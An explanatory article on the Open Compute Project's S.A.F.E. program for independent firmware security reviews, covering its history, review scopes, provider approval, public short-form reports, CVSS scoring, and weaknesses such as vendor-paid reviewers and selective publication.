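# The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. program for independent review of device firmware

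## Why cloud companies set up a shared firmware review

S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) is a program in which approved outside firms review the firmware of data-center devices. The device maker can then publish a signed summary of the review for all buyers to read. The Open Compute Project, a nonprofit through which large data-center operators and their suppliers share hardware designs, launched the program with Google and Microsoft in October 2023.

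### Firmware, and how a device reports it

Firmware is the low-level software that runs on a chip or device, beneath the operating system. In a server, the main processor, graphics processors (GPUs), network cards, storage drives and any reprogrammable chips on the board each have their own firmware, because each is a small computer. Different companies write these programs and update them on their own schedules. A Microsoft post from late 2024, *Securing Hardware and Firmware Supply Chains*, compares the hardware to bedrock and the firmware to the foundation on which all other software stands.

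The operating system starts after the firmware and relies on it, so it has difficulty detecting problems in the firmware. With Secure Boot, the firmware checks the signature of the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) and refuses to start it if the signature is invalid or missing. This does not solve the problem on its own. The firmware carries out the check, so the check offers no protection against a flaw in the firmware, as David Weston, then a director of operating-system security at Microsoft, explained in a 2019 comment reprinted in Redmond Channel Partner's *UEFI Migration Requirements for Dev Partners Coming Soon* (2022).

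A recent case illustrates the risk. Most server makers build their boot firmware on EDK II, an open-source project. In 2026 AI models at Google and at Anthropic independently found a flaw in its network-boot driver, which both companies traced to April 2008. According to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), an attacker who can reach a machine while it boots over the network can send it oversized error messages that overflow a fixed area of memory. The only certain result is a crash. Running the attacker's own code is harder and requires knowing the exact firmware build, but Google's engineers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot switched on. The EDK II maintainers rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale of severity. By early December nobody had reported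 a real attack and the repaired source code was available, but Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warned that the fix could take months to reach working machines.

An operator cannot rely on a device's firmware to identify itself, because an attacker who has replaced the firmware can make it report anything. Operators usually check hashes instead. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. When the device loads a piece of firmware, it computes the hash and stores it as a measurement. On request, the device signs its measurements with a secret key held in the chip and sends them out. The operator compares the measurements in this signed statement, called an attestation, with the hashes of firmware already known to be genuine.

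All of this depends on the small part of the chip that checks and measures everything else. Engineers call it the root of trust because nothing beneath it can check it, so the operator has to trust it. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust founded by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is the most important one for S.A.F.E. The operator can use the measurements to identify the firmware, but someone has to read the code to find out whether it has security vulnerabilities.

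### Many audits of the same device

Before 2023, the large cloud companies arranged their own firmware reviews. IOActive's *A SAFE Journey to Selling Devices to Cloud and Datacenter Providers* (2023) describes the process at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Its author had been chief security officer of Microsoft's Cloud and AI Security group before joining IOActive, a security firm that carries out S.A.F.E. reviews. Every device had to pass a security assessment before it could go into an Azure data center. Microsoft's staff and trusted outside firms read the code and tried to break into each key device. The vendor then fixed the problems and the testers repeated their work until the report came back "clean", and only then could Azure buy the device. This usually took several rounds. In years at Microsoft and IBM, the author never met a vendor that got security right on the first or even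 the third attempt.

The method worked device by device and scaled poorly. Azure had thousands of devices from hundreds of vendors, and their firmware kept changing. The vendors had a similar problem, because every big customer had its own list of demands, and the lists only partly overlapped. If ten cloud companies each audit the same hundred devices, they do a thousand audits for every generation of firmware. If they agreed to accept one another's results, they would need only a hundred.

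The results of firmware audits stayed private. In Microsoft's launch post, *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, Bryankel (2023) acknowledges that the assurance from an audit typically reached only the data-center company concerned. (The name is the account of Bryan Kelly, an Azure hardware architect.) A smaller operator buying the same network card had no way to learn what the auditors had found, or whether there had been an audit at all.

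Another weakness, according to the Open Compute Project's launch announcement, was that customers often commissioned a review at purchase and never repeated it, so problems introduced by later updates went undetected. This is perhaps the most serious of the complaints, because a review applies only to the code that the reviewers read. After an update, the device runs different code with a different hash, which the old report does not cover.

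These descriptions come from companies that built the program or sell reviews under it, and none of the companies quantifies the wasted work. But their accounts agree, and Microsoft and IOActive had run or worked in the system whose failings they describe.

Secrecy about source code added to the problem, because a thorough review requires the source and a vendor may not want to give it to a customer that is also a competitor. Microsoft, for example, designs some of its own data-center chips, including the security chip described in *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems*. The program's governing document, Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), lists easing "competitive objections" to sharing code for testing as one of its aims. An independent firm avoids this problem by reading the code under a confidentiality agreement and passing on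 only its conclusions.

The cloud companies did not rely only on existing security certifications such as Common Criteria, FIPS and PCI-DSS because, according to the framework, these measure compliance with exact criteria. The framework calls for specialists to read the code by hand and critique the design. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) add in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* that no earlier standard concentrated on firmware security. They work for NCC Group, another firm that performs the reviews.

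### From a draft to a program

The framework took more than two years to write. Its revision history dates the first draft to 2021 and lists nine contributors, including Kelly of Microsoft and Andres Lagar-Cavilla of Google. Updates followed in April and May 2023, and version 1.0 was finished in September. The public launch was on 17 October 2023, at the Open Compute Project's annual summit in San Jose. Version 1.1, from October 2024, added support for manifests, which are lists of files with their hashes.

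The launch announcement mentioned a standard checklist for each type of device, but the framework itself offers "lightweight review areas", which cover where a reviewer should look but not what a device must achieve. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes this as a gap, because vendors could get an audit but had no guidance on what to build. The Open Compute Project filled it in January 2026 with S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices), a companion set of concrete requirements for particular kinds of device.

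Google and Microsoft have led the work throughout. Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E* page lists Lagar-Cavilla and Amber Huffman of Google as contacts alongside Kelly, and the project's own page names Kelly and Jeff Andersen as leads. The two companies benefit because vendors now commission reviews that cloud companies used to arrange. According to the framework, operators should also accept important firmware updates faster as a result. Both companies sell computing to customers who would prefer not to have to trust their cloud company, and an outside firm's signature on the firmware gives those customers evidence from another source.

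The shared review has not replaced every private demand. Microsoft also requires Azure's hardware suppliers to follow supply-chain security processes of its own design.

AMD, Intel and the memory maker SK hynix joined at the launch. AMD had prepared a first public summary for a GPU, and SK hynix had prepared one for a storage drive. Intel gave a live demonstration that tied review results to attestation. The program appeals to vendors because they can work to one set of requirements instead of many and bring in a reviewer early, while a design is still easy to change. AMD mentioned "schedule efficiencies" in its statement at the time. A vendor with a published review also gets a listing on the Open Compute Project's marketplace, where data-center buyers look for equipment.

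Other kinds of company have followed. AMI (2025), which writes boot firmware for other companies' machines, described itself as the first and only independent firmware vendor with S.A.F.E. approval. EconoTimes reported in *PUFsecurity’s PUFrt Gains OCP Approval With Two Low-Severity Findings* that the program recognized PUFrt, a root-of-trust design from PUFsecurity, in October 2026.

The security firms gain paid work, and some of them helped write the rules. IOActive, for example, contributed to the device checklist and the criteria for choosing reviewers. The list of reviewers had three firms at launch and eight by late 2024. According to Microsoft's 2024 post, all five newcomers joined because existing customers asked them to. Those customers had been paying for private reviews for years and wanted public evidence of them, which suggests that the demand did not come only from the cloud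 companies.

Alex Matrosov, the founder of Binarly, thought the plan didn't go far enough. In Dark Reading's *OCP Launches SAFE to Standardize Firmware Audits*, he said that the program combined approaches the industry had tried before, and that manual code review is slow, costly and dependent on who does it. Binarly had disclosed more than 400 high-impact vulnerabilities that year, and vendors were slow to fix them. Matrosov wanted automated analysis, which Binarly sells, so he was not neutral, but his objection is a good one. Sharing reviews reduces how often people review the same code, but it doesn't make each review faster or keep tired reviewers from missing errors. The EDK II error was in public source code for eighteen years before two AI systems found it within months of each other. The program has since moved some way towards Matrosov's position, and from 1 January 2027 it will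 require reviewers to use AI-assisted analysis alongside their own.

### Microsoft's signing rule

In the first two years of S.A.F.E., vendors took part by choice or because customers pressed them to. In October 2025, Microsoft made the program compulsory for one class of firmware, with effects well beyond data centers.

Most modern machines start up through UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface), the standard that governs how boot firmware hands over to an operating system. When Secure Boot is on, the machine runs only boot code whose signature matches a certificate in its memory. Many machines hold Microsoft's certificates for third-party boot code, so a company that makes a bootloader, or a plug-in card with its own start-up code (an option ROM), sends the code to Microsoft to be signed. Without that signature, the code will not run on machines that rely on those certificates.

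Microsoft's first notice of the change left some doubt about who could do the audits. In *Signing with the new 2023 Microsoft UEFI certificates*, Pratishtha (2025) wrote that September that submitters would need an annual security audit from a "Microsoft-approved independent partner", but did not mention S.A.F.E. The rules are in a long-running post, kevintremblay (2021), *Microsoft UEFI Signing Requirements*. Microsoft's summary of version 9.0, which took effect on 20 October 2025, calls for annual independent reviews "via the OCP SAFE program" and an immediate audit after a vulnerability or a major change to the code.

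According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, Microsoft requires at least a Scope 1 audit, which reviews code and architecture, with no more than twelve months between audits. IOActive sells these audits, but Scope 1 is the lowest of the program's three levels, so the firm can hardly be exaggerating Microsoft's requirements.

SHIM, a small loader that lets Linux systems start under Secure Boot, is exempt from the independent audit. Microsoft signs the SHIM, and the SHIM then checks the Linux distributor's own boot code, so the distributor doesn't have to send every new version to Microsoft. The separate SHIM Review Board already examines these loaders, and Microsoft considers its process rigorous enough to replace the audit. However, the submitter still needs the audit as well if a submission includes proprietary code from outside the SHIM project and the board flags a risk in that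 code that it cannot cover.

The rule applies to code that companies submit from now on. Microsoft's older certificate expired in June 2026, but any machine that still holds the certificate will trust files already signed with it, audited or not. WeLiveSecurity's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* describes old signed SHIMs that an attacker could use to run malicious code during start-up with Secure Boot on, in part because these SHIMs trusted other bootloaders with known flaws. An annual audit of new submissions would not have removed them. Microsoft had to revoke them, and did so on 9 June 2026, four months after WeLiveSecurity's researchers reported the problem.

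## What a review examines and who may carry it out

The annual audit that Microsoft requires for boot code is an ordinary S.A.F.E. review at the lowest level. In any S.A.F.E. review, an approved outside firm, called a Security Review Provider, examines a device's design, its updatable firmware and its ROM (code that the manufacturer fixes permanently in the chip). The reviewers work from source code and internal design documents. According to IOActive, earlier device assessments relied on reverse engineering, working out how a finished product operates without seeing its source code.

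### From the choice of reviewer to the retest

The vendor usually starts the review, either before releasing a new device or after changing the firmware, but a customer such as a cloud company can also ask for one. The vendor picks a firm from the approved list, and the two agree in writing on what the reviewers will examine. The Open Compute Project's framework describes its list of review areas as incomplete and encourages the vendor to discuss the scope with the project's security group. The framework does not require the group's consent, so reviews of two similar devices can cover different areas.

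Next comes the threat model, a written account of what the device must protect, from whom, and through which points of attack. The framework asks for four parts:

- Security objectives, meaning what must never happen. For example, an attacker must not be able to bypass Secure Boot or put back an older version of the firmware.
- Adversaries, with their motives and abilities. An opportunist with access to the hardware is one case, and a well-funded group that can keep the device under hostile conditions for a long time is another.
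- Attack surfaces, meaning every point of entry, such as a command shell on a serial port or the wiring between two chips.
- Critical assets, such as secret keys and configuration data, with a note of whether each must stay secret, unaltered or available.

If the vendor has a threat model, the reviewers look for gaps in it. If not, they write one. The later stages follow the threat model, so reviewers are likely to spend little time on a point of entry that it doesn't list.

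Kondziela and colleagues explain, from their work at NCC Group, that the vendor gives the reviewers its code, architecture documents, circuit diagrams and board layouts, and makes its engineers available for questions. The reviewers then write a private report that gives the severity of each flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a suggested repair. The report also records how many days the reviewers spent and which areas they could not cover.

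The vendor decides which flaws to repair, and the reviewers test the repairs before they issue the final version. Atredis Partners, another review provider, prepares the public documents once the vendor has dealt with the findings it plans to address, so a review can end with known flaws still in the product. NCC Group's staff say they can refuse to produce the public summary if the vendor withholds so much information that they cannot cover the agreed scope.

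The framework suggests milestones for reviews during development, such as version 0.8 of the specifications. A flaw in a finished chip may force the vendor to redesign it and manufacture it again. Vendors don't have to publish the results of these early reviews.

### Three levels of attack

The program has three levels of review, called scopes, and each one adds harder attacks to those below it.

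Scope 1 covers code and architecture. According to Tetrel's *Open Compute Project*, a page by another review provider, it includes every interface an attacker can reach from outside the chip, including external memory, debug ports and the connection to the host computer. Reviewers check that the device runs only properly signed firmware and that an attacker can't bypass the signature check. They look for passwords and secret keys written into the code, because anyone who extracts such a key from one device may be able to use it on all the others. They also look for memory errors, such as code that writes past the end of the space reserved for a message, and for debugging access that the developers forgot to remove.

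Suppose a storage drive keeps its firmware in a separate memory chip and reads it twice, once to check the signature and again to run it. An attacker who controls the chip can supply the genuine firmware for the first reading and a malicious version for the second. Each step looks correct on its own, so a reviewer has to follow the whole sequence in the code to notice the problem.

A Scope 1 review also includes a description of powerful functions that aren't flaws in themselves, such as remote management and diagnostic commands. Customers can use the description to decide how far to isolate the device from the rest of their systems.

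Scope 2 concerns trust boundaries, the points where one part of a device decides whether to accept data or commands from another. Many processors contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects programs and data even from the operating system. Reviewers check that the isolation holds in both directions. They also examine the encryption on the links between a processor and devices such as GPUs. Kondziela and colleagues found that one product's designers had left the boundary between the main system and a new trusted execution environment unclear, so an attacker could use one to attack the other. For Scopes 2 and 3, IOActive also reads the hardware description code from which the manufacturer makes the chip.

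Scope 3 adds physical attacks. In fault injection, or glitching, an attacker disturbs the chip for an instant, for example with a dip in voltage, an electromagnetic pulse or a flash of light. If the timing is right, the chip may skip the instruction that rejects unsigned firmware. In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures a physical effect of the chip's operation, such as small changes in its power use, and calculates the secret key from the measurements. Some of this work is hands-on testing in a laboratory. NCC Group's reviewers recently injected faults into a device's main chip to try to get past its firmware checks during start-up, and quickly showed that such an attack was plausible. They had not carried out a complete attack, but the result was enough to show the vendor that the design needed attention.

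Different parts of the same processor can need different review scopes. The framework's example is a CPU whose root of trust holds a private key for the life of the device. An attacker who extracts that key could impersonate the device from then on, so the root of trust needs Scope 3. The cores that run ordinary programs hold no such key and may need only Scope 2. A buyer told that a processor had a Scope 3 review therefore needs to ask which part was reviewed at that scope.

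### No pass mark

Kondziela and colleagues write that the result of a S.A.F.E. review is only an assurance that a review took place by a common method, and that nobody passes or fails. S.A.F.E. has no equivalent to the certificates issued under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, or Common Criteria, an international scheme. A product earns a FIPS 140-3 certificate only if laboratory testing shows that it meets fixed requirements, while Common Criteria certificates are for products that meet a stated set of security claims.

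Microsoft made a stronger claim when it introduced the program, describing the result as a signed statement "to the quality of the component". NCC Group's account fits the framework better. A device can complete a review with a serious flaw still unrepaired, so buyers have to judge its quality from the findings rather than from the completed review alone. An advantage of this approach is that reviewers can criticize a poor design even if it would satisfy every item on a checklist. But interpreting the findings is hard for a small operator without firmware specialists.

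S.O.L.I.D., the companion document from January 2026, gives those buyers a baseline for what a device should do (Hummel, 2026, *Requirements*). For example, the root of trust must measure the firmware and everything else that affects security, including whether a debug mode is on. A device must refuse to return to older firmware, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall a version with a known flaw. Vendors must sign firmware with methods that can withstand future quantum computers. The root of trust must also be protected against fault injection and side-channel attacks.

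The requirements depend on the type of product, as a companion list by Hummel (2026) shows. All products share a common set. According to Semiconductor Engineering, GPUs and other accelerators must also meet requirements for system memory and the root of trust, network cards must meet those for networking, and drives must meet those for storage. Servers must also meet requirements for the machine as a whole, including a dedicated root of trust, preferably Caliptra.

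S.O.L.I.D. requires an approved firm to review the design and source code under S.A.F.E. and the vendor to publish the short-form report, the signed public summary. Vendors also declare which S.O.L.I.D. requirements they meet, and Tetrel checks these declarations during its S.A.F.E. reviews. According to Semiconductor Engineering, when a device misses a requirement, the reviewers record whether it is still secure and why.

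Even with S.O.L.I.D., the review is not pass/fail. Hummel asks vendors to follow the spirit of the requirements and states that products need not be free of vulnerabilities. Customers decide case by case whether to accept a particular flaw. S.O.L.I.D. also doesn't replace FIPS certification, and an expert decides whether a given product needs that certification.

IOActive uses the name "S.A.F.E. Product Requirements" for the security requirements, set by product type, that reviewers now check devices against. These are very probably S.O.L.I.D., because Semiconductor Engineering and Tetrel describe S.O.L.I.D. in the same role. The match is an inference, since IOActive's page doesn't mention S.O.L.I.D. and the Open Compute Project's texts on S.A.F.E. and S.O.L.I.D. don't use IOActive's term.

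IOActive says its reviewers list any gaps against the requirements in the long-form report, which is private. If other firms do the same, a buyer who reads only the public summary may not learn which requirements a device fails to meet. Semiconductor Engineering's article, which ends by promoting a review service from the test-equipment company Keysight, presents public requirements and public results as a way to make security visible to everyone. This is true only to the extent that the public results include the gaps.

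### How a firm wins approval

A firm that wants to carry out reviews first assesses itself against published criteria, the Open Compute Project explained at the launch. According to its *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, the foundation and the leaders of its security project examine the application, and the firm signs agreements and pays fees. A technical advisory committee judges the firm's business, management and technical skills as a whole.

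The committee gives the most weight to sample reports, which should show that the firm can find flaws and can justify a conclusion that a flaw probably doesn't exist. The second task takes much more work, as the Open Compute Project's framework notes, because one working attack proves that a flaw exists, while reviewers who argue that there is none have to explain which paths through the code they followed and why each is safe. If a report merely omits a topic, the reader can't tell whether the reviewers checked it. The committee also looks for published research and for software tools that the firm has released and maintained.

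A newly approved firm spends one year on probation. The committee can then renew its approval for one to three years, but someone must nominate the firm again for each renewal. The program can suspend or withdraw approval at any time. The framework gives two examples of technical mistakes that would justify this: losing control of the private key the firm uses to sign its reports, and endorsing firmware that contains hard-coded credentials. The second example sets something like a minimum standard, because a firm that endorses a device with a built-in password risks suspension or removal, even though no rule fails the device itself.

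Atredis Partners and IOActive each say they were among the original three review firms, a list that had grown to eight by November 2024. NCC Group, Tetrel, Keysight and the consulting firm ivision also offer S.A.F.E. reviews. These six are not a complete current list. The Open Compute Project lists approved providers in its membership directory.

### Reviewers paid by the vendor

The vendor chooses the reviewer and pays for the work. A firm that upsets its client with a harsh report may lose next year's contract, and a vendor with something to hide can look for the most lenient reviewer on the list. Financial auditors and credit-rating agencies have the same problem.

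The framework bars a firm from reviewing a company that controls it, and bars firms with ties to sellers of vulnerabilities or exploits. Neither rule covers conflicts of interest created by payment, which the program limits mainly through reputation and the threat of removal. Alfredo Pironti, who directs services at IOActive, says that a report "is only worth the reputation behind it". According to the framework, doubts about the quality of one report extend to all of the firm's reports, and a conflict of interest reduces the value of the whole program.

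This answer is partly convincing. The list is short, the firms sign their reports, and the large cloud companies that read those reports employ people who can recognize shallow work. These companies are the vendors' customers, and they also help decide which reviewers a vendor can choose from, since one of the project's two leaders, Bryan Kelly, works for Microsoft.

Few people can tell whether a review was too lenient, because outsiders don't see the source code or the private report. They may learn of a missed flaw only when someone else finds it, perhaps years later. Even then, it can be hard to know whether the reviewer was careless or unlucky.

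The framework also does not forbid a firm from both advising a vendor and reviewing its products, and its advice to bring in reviewers early encourages something close to this. IOActive offers to help vendors write threat models and define security requirements for new chips, and it also reviews finished products under S.A.F.E. Early advice probably improves a product's security more than a late inspection would, but a firm that helped shape a design has a reason to judge it favorably.

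Some of the firms also helped write the rules. Gunter Ollmann, whom IOActive (2026) names as its chief technology officer, is listed among the contributors to the framework's first draft. Atredis Partners worked on the method from 2022, and Tetrel's staff gave technical advice on both S.A.F.E. and S.O.L.I.D. Firmware security has few specialists, so writing sensible rules without them would have been difficult.

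### How much expert reading catches

Even honest and skilled reviewers miss flaws, and none of the firms reports how many theirs miss. The network-boot flaw in EDK II suggests how hard flaws can be to find.

Maintainers had revised this code four times since 2008, security auditors had read it, and several projects had fuzzed it, meaning they tested it automatically with malformed input. All of them missed the error, according to Anthropic's account, as reported in Faisal's *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (2026). Researchers disclosed nine other flaws in the same networking package in January 2024, but this one went unnoticed for more than two years afterward. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that the package had also lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023.

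Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a system built on its Gemini models. An engineer looks at the result only after the system has cross-checked possible flaws, removed duplicates and tested whether an attacker could reach the affected code. An unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw in early September from the code alone, without crash records or testing tools to guide it. It also wrote a fix, which Anthropic's researchers checked before sending it to the maintainers. The flaw was made public on 22 October.

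There is no evidence that a S.A.F.E. review missed the flaw. The boot-firmware company AMI had completed two S.A.F.E. audits by the summer of 2025, but nothing shows that they covered the network-boot driver (AMI, 2025). Still, Scope 1 reviewers should look for this kind of flaw, a memory error in code that handles messages from outside. They would have had to find it by reading the driver, because the framework's check for outdated third-party components covers only those with publicly known flaws, and nobody had published this one before October.

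The case is strong evidence that AI models can find errors that remain after years of expert reading, and that a program relying only on such reading would leave some of them in place. One flaw is not enough to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many others the auditors caught in the same code or how many the AI systems missed.

The program appears to have drawn the same conclusion, since IOActive reports that it will require AI-assisted review from January 2027. The October 2024 version of the project's framework contains no such rule and still describes the work as almost exclusively manual. IOActive is a credible source because it will have to follow the rule itself, but it does not explain which tools will qualify or how thoroughly reviewers must use them. Practice could therefore range from a quick automated scan to something like Google's system.

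IOActive's experts sort through the AI's findings and include the results in the private report to the vendor. This sorting is necessary because a long list of false alarms would waste the vendor's time and could hide a real flaw. AI analysis of code doesn't replace the hands-on part of Scope 3, in which people put the chip on a bench and try to make it fail.

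## What a published report shows and what approval means

A S.A.F.E. review can produce two reports. The vendor always receives a detailed one, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The vendor can then ask for a short-form report, a signed public summary that is the only report most buyers will see.

### The public summary

According to the Open Compute Project's framework, the detailed report covers the testing methods and a critique of the threat model as well as the flaws themselves. The short-form report is much thinner. It gives:

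- the vendor and the product
- the firmware version and its hash
- the scope of the review
- the open findings, each with a severity score and a brief summary
- the review provider's digital signature

Anyone with the provider's public key can use the signature to check that the provider issued the report and that nobody has altered it since. IOActive leaves out the names of functions and modules, so a reader may learn that a flaw exists without learning where it is in the code.

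A published report usually lists the flaws that remain after the vendor's repairs. The framework calls for all vulnerabilities to be listed, but Kondziela and colleagues describe a report that lists no issues once the vendor has fixed everything, and IOActive reports the results after its retest. An empty list may mean the reviewers found nothing, or that they found twenty flaws and the vendor fixed them all. Either way, this version has no known flaws left, but the list is a poor guide to how carefully the vendor writes code.

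The program also publishes the scope document, which describes what the vendor and the reviewers agreed the review would cover. The framework lets them keep their contract private except for the estimate of effort, so a buyer should be able to see roughly how much work the review was expected to take.

Early short-form reports were JSON files, a text format that both people and programs can read. IOActive's *Introduction & Importance of OCP S.A.F.E* links to one example, a 2023 report on an SK hynix storage drive. IOActive now issues the report as a signed CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest), a compact binary format for describing genuine firmware. The IETF, which writes many internet standards, says in *CoRIM* (2026) that the encoding suits hashing, signing and transmission between computers. Software that checks attestations can therefore use the report directly. CoRIM was still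 a draft standard in November 2026. Vendors may add a JSON copy for human readers.

### Severity scores

Most findings have a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The reviewer answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, including whether an attacker can use it over a network, only from the machine itself, or only with physical access. Other questions cover how difficult the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether a legitimate user has to do something first. The reviewer also rates the harm to the system's secrecy, integrity and availability. A standard method converts the answers to a number from 0 to 10. Scores below 4 count as low, and scores of 9 or more count as critical.

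A flaw in the remote-management firmware of AMD's Instinct MI300X, a GPU for AI work, lets an attacker read a small area of memory that should be out of reach. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-21950* gives it a low score of 1.8 because the attack is complex, requires local access and high privileges, and could do only slight harm to confidentiality and availability. The network-boot flaw in EDK II, which an attacker can reach over the network without a password, scored 9.5.

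Two competent people can score the same flaw differently. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2026) compares the answers that NIST, the US standards institute, and GitHub, a software platform, gave when scoring 40 flaws. They agreed on 236 of 320 answers, or about 74%. For one flaw, GitHub rated the harm to confidentiality as high and NIST rated it as none. These were ordinary software flaws scored under an older version of CVSS, but S.A.F.E. reviewers make the same kinds of judgment, so a small difference between two providers' scores shouldn't matter much to a buyer.

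IOActive scores hardware findings in Scope 3, the level that covers physical attacks, on the JIL scale instead of CVSS. JIL comes from smart-card testing and measures the time, skill and equipment an attack requires. Readers have to check which scale a report uses, because a high JIL score means the attack is hard, not that the flaw is serious, as a high CVSS score would.

### The PUFrt report

PUFrt, from PUFsecurity, is a block of circuitry that chip designers build into their chips to supply secrets to a root of trust. Tiny manufacturing differences give every chip a unique pattern of bits, known as a physical unclonable function (PUF). PUFrt uses this pattern to generate the chip's secret. It also contains write-once memory and a random-number generator.

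Tetrel completed a Scope 3 review of PUFrt on 29 July 2026. EconoTimes reports that Tetrel made two findings, both involving fault injection, and scored each 1.0 under CVSS 4.0.

Tetrel found that a fault could alter the configuration of the controls that hide stored bits and expose values that should stay hidden. It also found that faults could permanently change bits in the write-once memory and the PUF in a small percentage of attempts. Reporting a percentage implies that the reviewers ran the attack repeatedly and saw the bits change. EconoTimes's account is less clear about whether they also read out a hidden value.

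In the other finding, Tetrel judged that faults could make the random-number generator repeat its output, but did not observe this. If the output did repeat, an attacker might be able to guess keys made from it.

Tetrel said exploiting either flaw would take considerable specialist effort. The scores are probably low partly because the attacker must have the chip in hand, and CVSS rates physical attacks as less severe than attacks over a network. But a buyer who wants a Scope 3 review is presumably worried about attackers who can get hold of the chip, so the descriptions are more useful to that buyer than the scores.

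PUFsecurity (2026) announced the approval on 19 October. The version published by Design & Reuse, *PUFsecurity secures OCP SAFE approval for PUFrt semiconductor IP*, gives the scope of the review but omits both findings, which EconoTimes reported the same day.

The approval covers PUFrt at repository tag PM30C2 (a label for one state of the design files) and firmware version 8. PUFsecurity says that ASPEED, which makes management chips for servers, has already built PUFrt into its products. The approval does not extend to those products, because a chipmaker can make mistakes when connecting a sound component to the rest of a chip.

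### Other published reports

SK hynix has had at least two storage drives reviewed. The 2023 report on the PE9x10 covers threat modeling. In October 2025, Keysight completed a Scope 1 review of the PEB110's code and architecture, according to *SK hynix achieves first OCP S.A.F.E. recognition for SSD solution*. StorageNewsletter adds that Keysight's reviews also cover firmware updates and supply-chain integrity. It is unclear why the headline says "first" given the 2023 report, though threat modeling alone may not have earned recognition.

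AMI (2025) links to two reports from 2024. One, dated 10 October, covers the Aptio Community Edition boot firmware for one generation of AMD server processors. The other, dated 10 December, covers the MegaRAC Community Edition, firmware for the small controller that lets operators manage a server remotely. Both editions are open source, and AMI uses them as a basis for customer work. AMI advertises "S.A.F.E verified development services", but a version it adapts for a particular server has a different hash and needs its own report.

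Microsoft is a vendor in the program as well as one of its leaders. In 2026, it released a S.A.F.E. audit report for the Azure Integrated HSM security chip, along with the chip's firmware source code. The chip is in every new Azure server, and it creates and uses encryption keys without exposing them to the server's memory.

AMD's Instinct MI300X also has a report, and Virtium describes its StorFly-HS boot drive as certified under the program. NCC Group reviewed Caliptra itself in 2023. Together with PUFrt, that makes at least nine products from six companies and one open-source project. The total is probably higher, because vendors don't have to announce their reports and each new firmware version can have its own. The definitive list is the Open Compute Project's online repository, which organizes reports by vendor, year and product. Nine is still a small number compared with the thousands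 of devices that Azure alone had to assess.

### What approval means

A product gains S.A.F.E. approval when its short-form report appears in the Open Compute Project's repository. The approval covers one product running one firmware version. According to the Open Compute Project's *about ocp safe*, the vendor may then use the S.A.F.E. logo, and buyers can find the report beside the product on the project's marketplace. The framework does not require anyone to decide at this point whether the findings are acceptable.

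Companies often use a stronger word than "approval". AMI called its approval a "certification", and so did Steve Helvie, a vice president of the Open Compute Project, in the same announcement. The word is misleading because a S.A.F.E. review has no pass mark.

A product can gain approval with known flaws, as PUFrt did. Its flaws were minor, but the framework sets no maximum severity score. A vendor could leave a more serious flaw unrepaired, publish the report and still gain approval, unless the flaw is one that reviewers risk suspension for endorsing, such as a hard-coded password. Some reports are expected to list open flaws, and the framework suggests that vendors submit those reports themselves so that they can control how the news comes out.

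If a vendor updates a product's firmware after gaining approval, the approval doesn't cover the new version. The framework requires a review of every production version, but a vendor can still ship an update without one. If that update fixes a security flaw, the buyer has to choose between the approved version, which still has the flaw, and the fixed version, which hasn't been reviewed.

Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) described three flaws in the MI300X's management controller, one of high severity. AMD (2026) issued release notes for new MI300X firmware in May 2026, and a report tied to an earlier version would not cover that firmware. AMD plans no fix for the memory-reading flaw that scored 1.8, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2024-21950* (2026). There is no sign that a S.A.F.E. review missed any of these flaws, since the management firmware may have been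 outside its scope.

The framework has rules for suspending a review firm but none for withdrawing a report when someone discovers a new flaw. A report therefore records only what the reviewers knew when they finished, and buyers still have to keep up with later security notices.

A vendor that dislikes the result may publish nothing. The product then doesn't gain approval, but the public doesn't learn that it was reviewed. IOActive tells vendors that they can delay publication or "not publish at all", and NCC Group releases nothing without the vendor's explicit request. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a product without a report is unreviewed, under repair or seriously flawed. The framework also has no rule against commissioning a second review from another firm and publishing only the better report.

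### Who controls the record

Because vendors choose what to publish, the public record probably makes firmware look safer than it is. Suppose reviewers examine 100 products and 30 still have a serious flaw at the end of the review. If vendors publish 60 of the 70 good reports but only 5 of the 30 bad ones, about 8% of the 65 published reports will list a serious flaw, compared with 30% of all the products reviewed. These numbers are invented, but the bias will exist whenever vendors are more willing to publish good results.

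Publicly describing a flaw before it is repaired helps attackers, and firmware is slow to repair. The framework therefore lets the vendor embargo findings that need a long time to fix, for up to the usual industry limit, typically 90 days. The vendor can hold back the whole report or publish it without the embargoed findings.

Leaving findings out is the more worrying option, because a product could gain approval while its report omits a flaw that the vendor and the reviewers know about. The framework is not entirely consistent on this point, since elsewhere it describes publication as happening after any embargo ends, which would prevent such omissions. It also doesn't specify whether a vendor has to add the missing findings later.

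Ninety days can be too short for firmware. Nearly five months or more passed between Google's discovery of the EDK II flaw and its disclosure. In December, The Hacker News reported that manufacturers were still releasing fixed firmware, model by model. Strictly enforcing the 90-day norm would sometimes expose machines that have no fix yet. But the norm puts no pressure on a vendor that never intends to publish.

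IOActive says that vendors can share embargoed findings with cloud companies under a nondisclosure agreement before the public report comes out. This lets a large operator protect its machines early, for example by isolating the affected devices. A small operator without such an agreement gets the information later or never. Microsoft promised in its launch post that results would be "accessible to the entire community", but the vendor still decides whether and when to release them.

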